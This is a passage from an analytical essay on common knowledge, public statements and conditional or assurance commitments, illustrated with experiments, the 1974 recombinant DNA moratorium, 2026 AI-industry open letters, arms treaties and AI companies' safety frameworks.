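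Laboratories could use the same approach. If a journal's warning is certain to reach every director before any of them has to decide, it doesn't matter that some read it on Monday and others on Thursday. The definition does not solve the e-mail game, where messages can get lost and one event can happen without the other. Gonczarowski and Moses describe a version that uses common p-belief instead, for cases where the penalties for a mismatch are finite.

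### Experiments with messengers and loudspeakers

In experiments published in 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people respond to these differences. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that there were four experiments with 1,033 people. Participants played online in pairs as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a certain profit, or try to combine hot dogs and buns for a larger profit that they earned only if both chose to work together.

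The psychologists varied what participants knew about the chance to earn more. Some knew of it but not whether their partner did. Others also knew that their partner knew, and a third group also knew that their partner knew that they knew. For a fourth group, a loudspeaker announced it to everybody. With private knowledge, about 15 per cent tried to work together, compared with about 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge, according to rounded figures Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015).

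If Karl behaved like these participants, Rosa would be about 50 per cent confident after a private message that he would hold back, so she would publish. After a public announcement she would be 85 per cent confident, so she would hold back too. But a public announcement would not be enough for six laboratories that decided independently, because the chance of all five rivals holding back would be only 44 per cent.

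Thomas also said that the figure for private knowledge stayed at about 15 per cent when the psychologists changed the payoffs or the number of people. That is surprising if people compare their confidence with a threshold, because both changes should affect what they do. Participants may instead follow a simpler rule, such as trusting anything announced to everyone.

### When people mistake shared knowledge for common knowledge

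Thomas and his co-authors told their participants who knew what. People often have to work that out for themselves, and *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2025) uses a game to test how well they do this. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows their own arrival time but not the other's. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. The players do slightly worse if both go to the office than if both go to the canteen, and far worse if they go to different places.

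A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and has to go to the office, so the office is the safer choice. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and chooses the office for this reason, so the office is safer for her too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. The players never have common knowledge that both arrived before 9:00, and the only strategy that always avoids a mismatch is for both to go to the office every day.

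In 2019 the researchers recruited 680 people online, who started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. A separate group of 122 students in Denmark played up to 30 rounds without real money. After each choice, players said how sure they were that their colleague had made the same choice, and they lost more for a mismatch if they had been confident.

Two online players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80, but players kept $2.36 on average. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. At 8:50, players were about equally likely to choose the canteen or the office. Those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that the canteen was safe, although at 8:30 a player knows only that both are early and that the colleague knows this too.

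The low earnings don't prove that individual players chose badly. As Bolander and colleagues acknowledge, always going to the office is safe only if the colleague does the same. A player who did so alone would often have missed a colleague who went to the canteen. The players' confidence is more worrying, because in follow-up questions and interviews they claimed to have common knowledge and said that coordination was guaranteed.

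De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, measured this kind of mistake. In one study, participants watched videos, such as one in which two security guards saw somebody spill coffee. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed that each could have beliefs about the other's beliefs to any depth. When the guards were hidden from each other, 17.5 per cent still agreed, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything. In an earlier study with written stories, the figures were 63.3 per cent for public events and 23.3 per cent when one person had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. Most participants therefore recognised common knowledge when an event was public, but a sizeable minority also saw it where there was none.

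### Testing whether an announcement has worked

After making an announcement, an organiser should first check that it covered both the directors' view of the danger and their willingness to hold back if the others do.

The announcement must also reach whoever makes the decision. If a funder can overrule Karl, Rosa's confidence depends on whether the funder has heard the announcement and knows that Rosa has heard it too.

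The next step is to check whether the director with the best excuse for missing the announcement would still hold back, because in both the e-mail game and the canteen game the failure to coordinate starts with the person who has the weakest evidence. If this director would hold back, the others have no reason to worry about her. Counting confirmations from the better-informed directors can't replace this check, and neither can a series of smaller meetings. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together.

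The organiser can then privately ask each director how likely it is that all the others will hold back, and how likely it is that all the others are confident enough to hold back. The table gives invented answers for Rosa, Karl and Ines, who directs a third laboratory. All three need 67 per cent confidence that both others will hold back.

| Director | Both others will hold back | Both others are confident enough |
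|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 85 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Karl | 80 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Ines | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |

The announcement has failed, because Ines will publish. Suppose the organiser reassures her and her first answer rises to 75 per cent. All three are now above the threshold, but Karl's answers are inconsistent. He is 80 per cent sure that the others will hold back, yet only 45 per cent sure that they are confident enough to do so. If he notices this, he may lower his first answer and publish. He needs to learn that Rosa and Ines are confident, and they need to know that he has learned it.

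Directors may exaggerate their confidence to encourage their rivals, and some will assume too readily that everyone knows what they know. To detect the second problem, the organiser can ask the same questions about another commitment that each director has heard of only privately. If the directors report just as much confidence in that one, their confidence in the announced commitment probably doesn't come from the announcement.

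## Making agreement public

If Rosa, Karl and four other directors sign a public statement, it becomes common knowledge that all six have promised to hold back. It may not be common knowledge that they will do so, because a promise is easy to make.

### Aumann's objection

In the assurance version of the running example, suppose Rosa promises Karl that she will hold back. If she means it, she wants him to hold back too, because she then gets 4 instead of 0. If she intends to publish, she still wants him to hold back, because she then gets 3 instead of 2. She would make the same promise either way, so Karl learns nothing from it about her plans.

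Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), the objection persuaded John Harsanyi to drop his earlier ranking of equilibria and use risk dominance alone.

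The economist Joseph Farrell thought it mattered whether Rosa decides what to do before or after she speaks. If she has already decided to publish, Aumann is right. But if she speaks first and expects Karl to believe her, she also expects him to hold back. She then gets 4 by keeping her promise and 3 by breaking it, so she has a reason to keep it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin call such a promise self-committing. Her promise would not be self-committing in the version with the grant, because she would get 5 by breaking it.

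Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would work anyway. Charness points out that both views are logically consistent. If Rosa expects Karl to ignore her promise, she does best to publish, and he is right to ignore it. We cannot work out by logic alone which expectation people will have.

### What happens when players can make promises

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let players announce what they intended to do before they played a stag hunt. A player who did not cooperate got the same payoff whatever the other player did, so she had nothing to gain from falsely promising to cooperate, and Aumann's objection did not apply.

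Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) repeated this game in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* and added a second one in which a player could gain from a false promise. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds against different opponents. Both players typed their intentions at the same time.

Charness ran three games with 252 participants in Barcelona in which a player could gain from making a false promise. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking it on paper. To test Farrell's idea, some senders had to choose their action before they wrote the message, and the receivers knew this. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

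| Experiment | Who sent messages | Could a false promise pay? | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | Both players | No | 2 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Both players | Yes | 6 per cent | 19 per cent |
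| Charness, message before action | One player | Yes | 16 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Charness, action before message | One player | Yes | 13 per cent | 38 per cent |

The two experiments in which people could gain from a false promise had very different results. In one of Charness's games, which has the same 67 per cent confidence threshold as the running example, senders promised to cooperate 112 times and kept the promise 107 times, so Karl could have been 96 per cent confident in such a promise. In Clark and colleagues' second game, people who promised to cooperate did so only 45 per cent of the time, which would have left Karl's confidence well below the threshold.

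Charness ran the second Manchester game again in Barcelona with one sender per pair, and both players cooperated 84 per cent of the time, so the payoffs do not explain the gap. He suggests, without reaching a firm conclusion, that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust a handwritten message more than a typed one, or that students in the two cities may have expected different things of their partners. These results are awkward for anyone planning a joint statement, because a text that everyone signs at once looks more like the Manchester experiment than the Barcelona one.

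The results for a prisoner's dilemma are clearer. Charness found that senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 and kept the promise 7 times.

The order of events also matters. When receivers knew that the sender had already acted, some groups in Barcelona still cooperated nearly every time, but others soon stopped altogether. An organiser should therefore ask for signatures before the directors decide, because a signature from a laboratory that everyone believes has already decided may persuade nobody.

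### Choices in drafting a joint statement

Organizers of a public statement must first decide who should sign it. As with a survey, the views of junior staff may be a poor guide to what their directors will do.

A signature must also distinguish directors who would hold back from those who would not. Suppose Rosa thinks Karl is equally likely to be either kind. If both kinds would sign, his signature leaves her confidence at 50 per cent. If directors who would hold back always sign but the others sign only a quarter of the time, his signature raises her confidence to 80 per cent, which is above her threshold. Signing must therefore be unattractive to directors who plan to publish.

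Damage to a signer's reputation can do this. Suppose that publishing after signing lowers a director's payoff by 0.5 because she loses standing. Publishing alone is then worth 2.5 instead of 3, and joint publishing 1.5 instead of 2, so her confidence threshold falls from 67 to 50 per cent. In the version with the grant, publishing alone would still be worth 4.5, more than the 4 from joint restraint, so having signed would not keep her from publishing.

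A signer risks her reputation only if others can tell when she has broken her word, and that depends on how specific the text is. Almost anyone can sign a call for responsible research, publish a dangerous result, and claim to have handled it responsibly. If the text is instead a promise not to publish a named result before a named date, others can easily check whether she kept it. But fewer people will sign such a promise, so an organiser who wants many signatures will be tempted to make the text vaguer.

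Organisers must also decide whether to publish names together or one by one. In the earlier threshold example, only one scientist objected in one group of ten and none did in another, although all ten in each group would have signed together.

Getting ten people to sign at once is hard, but an organiser can keep the names hidden until a set number have signed. If that number is three, each scientist knows that her name will appear only with at least two others. In the group that stalled, the scientists with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2 sign, and in the group that never started, those with thresholds of 1, 1 and 2 do. In either group, the organiser then publishes the three names, the scientist with a threshold of 3 adds hers, and the rest follow until all ten have signed.

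Setting the required number of signatures too high is risky. If the organiser waits for all ten scientists to sign and one refuses, the organiser never publishes the other nine names. The signers must also trust the organiser to keep a failed list secret.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria might spread among people or animals, with unpredictable effects. Scientists had discussed such hazards informally for some time. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 when about 80 people, including the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, talked about the hazards over beer until midnight. Berg gave up a risky experiment, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, others were planning the same one.

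In June 1973, some 140 molecular biologists met in New Hampshire at a Gordon Research Conference, a private scientific meeting. They voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks of recombinant DNA. They also voted to publish the letter in the journal Science. If they had written only to the Academy, biologists who missed the meeting would not have known that so many colleagues were worried.

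The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The result was the "Berg letter", *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues, 1974). Its 11 signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories asked only that nobody lightly undertake a third type, which used other animal DNA.

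The letter came out on 26 July 1974. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that it appeared in Science, Nature and the Academy's journal, and that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, decided to sign it together. David Baltimore, another signatory, had already read the committee's statement aloud at a meeting on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor.

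It became common knowledge among molecular biologists that the leading groups thought these experiments too risky for the moment and were putting off their own. These were largely the people who decided, since the head of a laboratory usually chose its experiments. The text was also narrow enough for a biologist to tell whether it covered a planned experiment.

Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can mean only that no breach became known. Complying was also easy for most biologists, because the moratorium didn't affect most of their work and they had to wait only about seven months for the next decision. Some may have complied because they also feared the bacteria, whatever they expected their rivals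 to do.

That next decision came in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where about 150 scientists met with lawyers and others. According to the meeting's report, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), participants were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. *Trust in Science* explains that they replaced the blanket ban with more detailed conditions and lifted part of it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for the work it paid for. From then on, a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants as well as its reputation.

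### "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the US military used in its most sensitive systems. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI and Google to accept the "all lawful purposes" terms, which xAI had already accepted, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

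On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). They urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*) and to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight.

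The open letter's list of signers grew in public. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and mentioned a separate letter from more than 100 Google AI staff to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the open letter's total at almost a thousand.

That same evening, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to give the signers what they wanted. In a memo to staff obtained by Axios, he wrote that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted humans involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He added that OpenAI would see whether it could reach a deal with the Pentagon that fit these principles.

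He announced the deal the next day. That same day, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using its products.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

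OpenAI argues that these limits are stronger than the contract wording suggests. It runs the models only in the cloud, which it considers unsuitable for fully autonomous weapons. It keeps control of its safety systems, and its own security-cleared staff will monitor the work. It also says that later changes in the law would not loosen the contract. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered the public no proof. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

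It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke ranks. The signers had asked their leaders to refuse permission for two uses, and OpenAI claims to have done so. The answer would be clear if the signers had instead asked their leaders to refuse any contract for "all lawful purposes" until Anthropic's dispute was over.

Google's leaders were less ambiguous. On 27 April more than 560 employees urged Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse a classified military deal. Hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a report that Google would adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business*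 (2026) reported that Google would have no veto over how the Pentagon used its models. A spokesperson said Google still believed that nobody should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Tom's Hardware reported that in February, after an ethics review, Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms.

The February letter made it common knowledge among employees of both companies, and among anyone following the news, that hundreds of those employees wanted the same two limits. After Altman's memo became public, people also knew that he claimed to want those limits too. They did not know which contract terms either company would refuse, and the signers could not decide that because their leaders negotiated the contracts.

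The Pentagon could also change the payoffs by punishing companies that refuse. If punishment lowers the value of restraining alone in the running example from 0 to −2, the confidence threshold rises from 67 to 80 per cent. If the government can punish every company that refuses, the value of joint restraint falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from proceeding alone, and even full confidence in the others no longer makes restraint worthwhile. The signers' argument therefore works only if the Pentagon would lose too much by punishing all the companies together. This was plausible in February. Axios observed that a common stand by the leading companies could make it much harder to replace Claude.

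Courts have upheld part of Anthropic's punishment. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. In August a federal court in California rejected one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, as the majority read the second law, it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, and the company did not need to have had malicious intent.

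In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider, warning that the designation could discourage other developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

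### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Five months after the February letter, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI systems that do AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

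The statement had more than 1,100 signatures almost from the start, so its organisers had probably collected most of them in advance. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Senior staff at Google and Google DeepMind signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes this breadth to careful wording. The signers asked for preparation without asking anyone to slow down yet. They wrote of "pacing" AI development where others had called for a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. People who disagreed about how likely those dangers were could therefore sign the same text.

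They did disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the statement's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

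John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The statement did make it common knowledge among the leading companies that senior people at most of them wanted the option of slowing down together. Nobody learned whether any company would slow down if the others did, because the signers had not been asked to promise that.

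Some signers had real power over the decision, including Amodei, who ran his company and later published his own pacing plan in September. But the signers were asking for government action, which none of them controlled. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. thezvi also noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was missing. If joint restraint fails when any one developer goes ahead, xAI's absence left the others without the assurance they needed.

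### How a statement can backfire

A public list of names also shows who has not signed. Suppose there are 100 laboratories, each with one main rival. Their directors believe that 70 of them are willing to hold back, and that half of the willing ones would sign a public statement. Their 70 per cent confidence that a rival is willing is just above the threshold of 67 per cent, so the willing laboratories would hold back if there were no statement. The directors expect 35 signatures, but the statement gets 30. They conclude that only 60 laboratories are willing, which is below the threshold, so all 60 publish.

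Such numbers are easy to misread. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the July signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signers | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

The 96 per cent of these employees who did not sign may not all have disagreed with the text. Many may never have seen it before its release, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Others may have agreed with it but feared for their careers. An anonymous survey, unlike a list of signatures, could separate these groups from people who disagreed. The differences between companies may matter more than the total, since an Anthropic employee who hoped for equal support at Google might lose some confidence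 after seeing the figures.

A statement can also reveal that its signers have little influence. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with April 2026, when close to 600 employees signed their letter and Google's leaders went ahead anyway. Those leaders might previously have worried about another revolt like the one in 2018, but now that everyone has seen them ignore a letter, the next one may worry them less.

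Even a statement with strong support can do harm if signers do not keep their word. In the second game that Clark and colleagues ran, messages raised the share of pairs in which one player cooperated alone from 27 to 47 per cent. Many players had trusted a promise and received nothing. Cooperating alone is the worst possible result for a laboratory in the running example, and a director who has experienced it once will probably need more than a signature next time.

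## Writing commitments that take effect only when others join

A director in the running example gets 0 if she keeps a promise that her rival breaks. A conditional commitment is a promise to restrain that applies only if named others restrain too, so it gives her a way out. Suppose Rosa may withdraw once she finds that Karl has published, and that she then gets s instead of 0. She expects 4p + s(1 − p) from restraint, so her confidence threshold falls from 2/3 to

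(2 − s) / (3 − s)

If Rosa recovers half of the 2 points she would have had by publishing alongside Karl, s is 1 and she needs at least a 1/2 chance that he will hold back. If she recovers almost all of them, s is 1.8 and the threshold falls to 1/6. The right to withdraw also helps in groups. With six laboratories deciding independently, Rosa needs 92 per cent confidence in each rival without that right, but 70 per cent with it if s is 1.8.

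Her right to withdraw also affects Karl, because if he publishes alone, he keeps his advantage only until she catches up. Suppose that in the version with the grant, this reduces what he gets by publishing alone from 5 to 3.5. Joint restraint is worth 4 to him, so he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

All this depends on Rosa having time to respond, and she may not in a race with a decisive finish. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rival states and finds that the threat of punishment weakens as they come to believe that artificial general intelligence is near. A right to withdraw is therefore most useful early in such a race.

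### Contracts that need every signature

An assurance contract is a commitment that takes effect only when a set number of parties have signed. Until then no signer has to hold back, so signing can't leave anyone holding back alone. Suppose Rosa and Karl are in the version with the grant. A lawyer offers them a contract that obliges both to hold back once both have signed, with a penalty that makes any breach unprofitable. The table shows Rosa's payoffs.

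| | Karl signs | Karl does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa signs** | 4 | 2 |
| **Rosa does not sign** | 2 | 2 |

Signing cannot leave her worse off, whatever she believes about Karl. The contract therefore solves a prisoner's dilemma that trust could not, but only because it includes a binding penalty. Without the penalty, both directors could sign and then publish in the hope of getting 5.

Rosa may still not bother to sign. If she thinks Karl will refuse, she expects to get 2 whether or not she signs, so a legal bill or an awkward conversation with her funder may be enough to put her off. Both directors must also learn that the contract has taken effect. If the last signature is sent in a letter that may get lost, they face the two generals' problem, so the contract should take effect through a public register that both can see.

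Free riding becomes possible again when the contract takes effect with fewer than all the signatures, as it was in the group of five researchers when four were enough for a norm to succeed. Suppose five laboratories each have a risky line of research. A laboratory that gives it up loses 1 but makes all five safer, which is worth 0.5 to each. A laboratory that gives up its research alone is 0.5 worse off, so none does, although each would gain 1.5 if all five did. A contract that requires all five signatures is as safe to sign as Rosa's. The table shows what happens to one director if the contract requires only four.

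| Signatures from the other four | If she signs | If she stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| Four | 1.5 | 2 |

If she thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to sign, she expects to gain 0.20 by signing. At 90 per cent she expects to lose 0.04, so she stays out.

Requiring every signature removes this temptation but gives every laboratory a veto. If each of five laboratories has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing for other reasons, a contract that needs all five fails 41 per cent of the time, while one that needs four fails 8 per cent. Where one publication is enough to create the danger, the contract must require all five signatures, because a laboratory that did not sign could still publish.

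### Paying people to sign

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed overcoming the remaining hesitation with a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do. With a bonus of 0.5, Rosa gets 2.5 by signing if Karl refuses and 4 if he signs, compared with 2 if she refuses. Signing is strictly better for her whatever she expects Karl to do, and the same is true for him, so both sign and the organiser doesn't have to pay the bonus.

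The organiser, rather than the directors, now bears the risk that someone will refuse to sign. Suppose the organiser charges each of six laboratories 0.3 if the contract succeeds and pays each signatory a bonus of 0.5 if it fails. The organiser receives 1.8 if all six sign and owes 2.5 if one refuses, so it can expect to break even only if it is at least 58 per cent sure that all six will sign.

A bonus can also attract directors who sign only for the money. If everybody knows that one director will refuse, the others can sign to collect the bonus, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would hold back. The bonus also doesn't prevent free riding when four signatures out of five are enough, because a director who expects the other four to sign still prefers a payoff of 2 to 1.5.

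Timothy Cason, Alex Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas reported in 2021 that, in laboratory experiments, bonuses for early contributors made crowdfunding more likely to succeed. The experiments involved small sums, and a bonus seems unlikely to persuade a government that thinks its security is at stake.

### When treaties take effect

Most arms control and environmental treaties are a kind of assurance contract, because they enter into force only after enough states have ratified them. The conditions for entry into force differ widely between treaties.

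| Treaty | Ratifications needed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 parties with at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states on a list | No |

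The test ban has not taken effect because each listed state has a veto. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. A simple count, such as 65 ratifications, is easier to reach, but it may not include the states that matter most. The Montreal rule counted states' shares of the harmful activity, and an agreement on AI could count their shares of computing power.

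The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was to take effect only when every state in the region had joined and certain other conditions were met, but any state could waive these conditions for itself. Mexico and others did so, and the treaty was in force among them from 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver, so the treaty did not bind them until they waived the conditions in 1994.

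Jobst Heitzig and co-authors went further in 2023, proposing mutually conditional binding commitments for climate policy. Each party states how much it will do if the others do a given amount, and the mechanism selects the most ambitious set of actions that satisfies everyone's conditions. They based the idea partly on a compact among American states, whose members will give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once states with a majority of electors have joined.

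Suppose three directors offer to give up risky experiments, depending on how many the other two give up between them.

| Director | Smaller offer | Larger offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 if the others give up 5 | 5 if they give up 9 |
| Karl | 4 if the others give up 5 | 6 if they give up 10 |
| Ines | 2 if the others give up 5 | 4 if they give up 8 |

The larger offers are 5 experiments from Rosa, 6 from Karl and 4 from Ines. Rosa and Ines together give up only 9, short of the 10 Karl requires, so he drops to 4. Rosa's rivals now give up 8, so she drops to 3. Ines's rivals then give up 7, so she drops to 2. At 3, 4 and 2 every condition holds, and the directors give up 9 experiments in all. If Karl had required only 9, all three larger offers would have stood and the directors would have given up 15. Parties to such a scheme therefore need a chance to see the result and revise their offers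 before the offers become binding.

### Drafting the condition

The value of a conditional promise depends on how it describes what the others must do. In March 2026 a group called StopTheRace.ai planned protests outside AI companies' offices, asking each to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do so. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. An executive gives up little by agreeing, since a single start-up that refused would keep the condition from being met, and so rivals learn little from the agreement. They would learn more from a promise that depended on five named developers, because it would be riskier to make.

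The commitment must also define what counts as stopping. A company might halt its largest training runs but continue small experiments that make the next large run more efficient, and its rivals might not call that a pause. A common measure would help. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, called on other companies to do the same, and proposed the figure as a way of pacing development. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A perplexity of ten means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, and a limit on perplexity would miss gains from later stages of training.

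Somebody then has to judge whether the condition holds. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme triggered by a test result. When a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They all analyse the danger, take precautions, and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. The first of four versions is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In another, a single auditor tests the models of all participating developers.

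Under the scheme, a developer that finds a danger in its own model has less to lose by disclosing it, because it does not fall behind while it deals with the problem. The scheme may also give a developer that is behind a reason to welcome a failed test, because the leaders would have to stop. An auditor who decides how much work each failure should halt could limit that incentive. A separate problem is what evidence would satisfy an auditor or a rival. RAND argues that a state cannot prove its compliance unless it can first see what its own AI industry is doing.

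The value of s depends on how quickly Rosa finds out that Karl is carrying on and how soon the terms let her leave. Suppose she loses 0.2 for every month in which he carries on while she holds back. If she takes two months to find out and must then give three months' notice, s is 1 and her threshold is 50 per cent. If she finds out after one month and can leave at once, s is 1.8 and her threshold is 17 per cent.

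That seems to favour an immediate exit, but Karl has the same right. If either can leave at any moment for any reason, neither can rely on the other for long. A drafter can allow an immediate exit after an auditor confirms a breach and require long notice from a party that changes its mind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that led to the withdrawal.

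### What AI companies have promised about their rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's abilities, whether or not rivals paused too. From 2024, however, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger point without such safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

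A company well ahead of its rivals can pause and may still be ahead when it resumes. But a commitment to pause when ahead is different from a commitment to pause if rivals do. If two evenly matched companies will each pause only with a significant lead, neither will pause, even if each would gladly stop alongside the other. Astral Codex Ten noted in March that Anthropic had expressed interest in a mutual pause but had not explicitly committed to one in its new policy.

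OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

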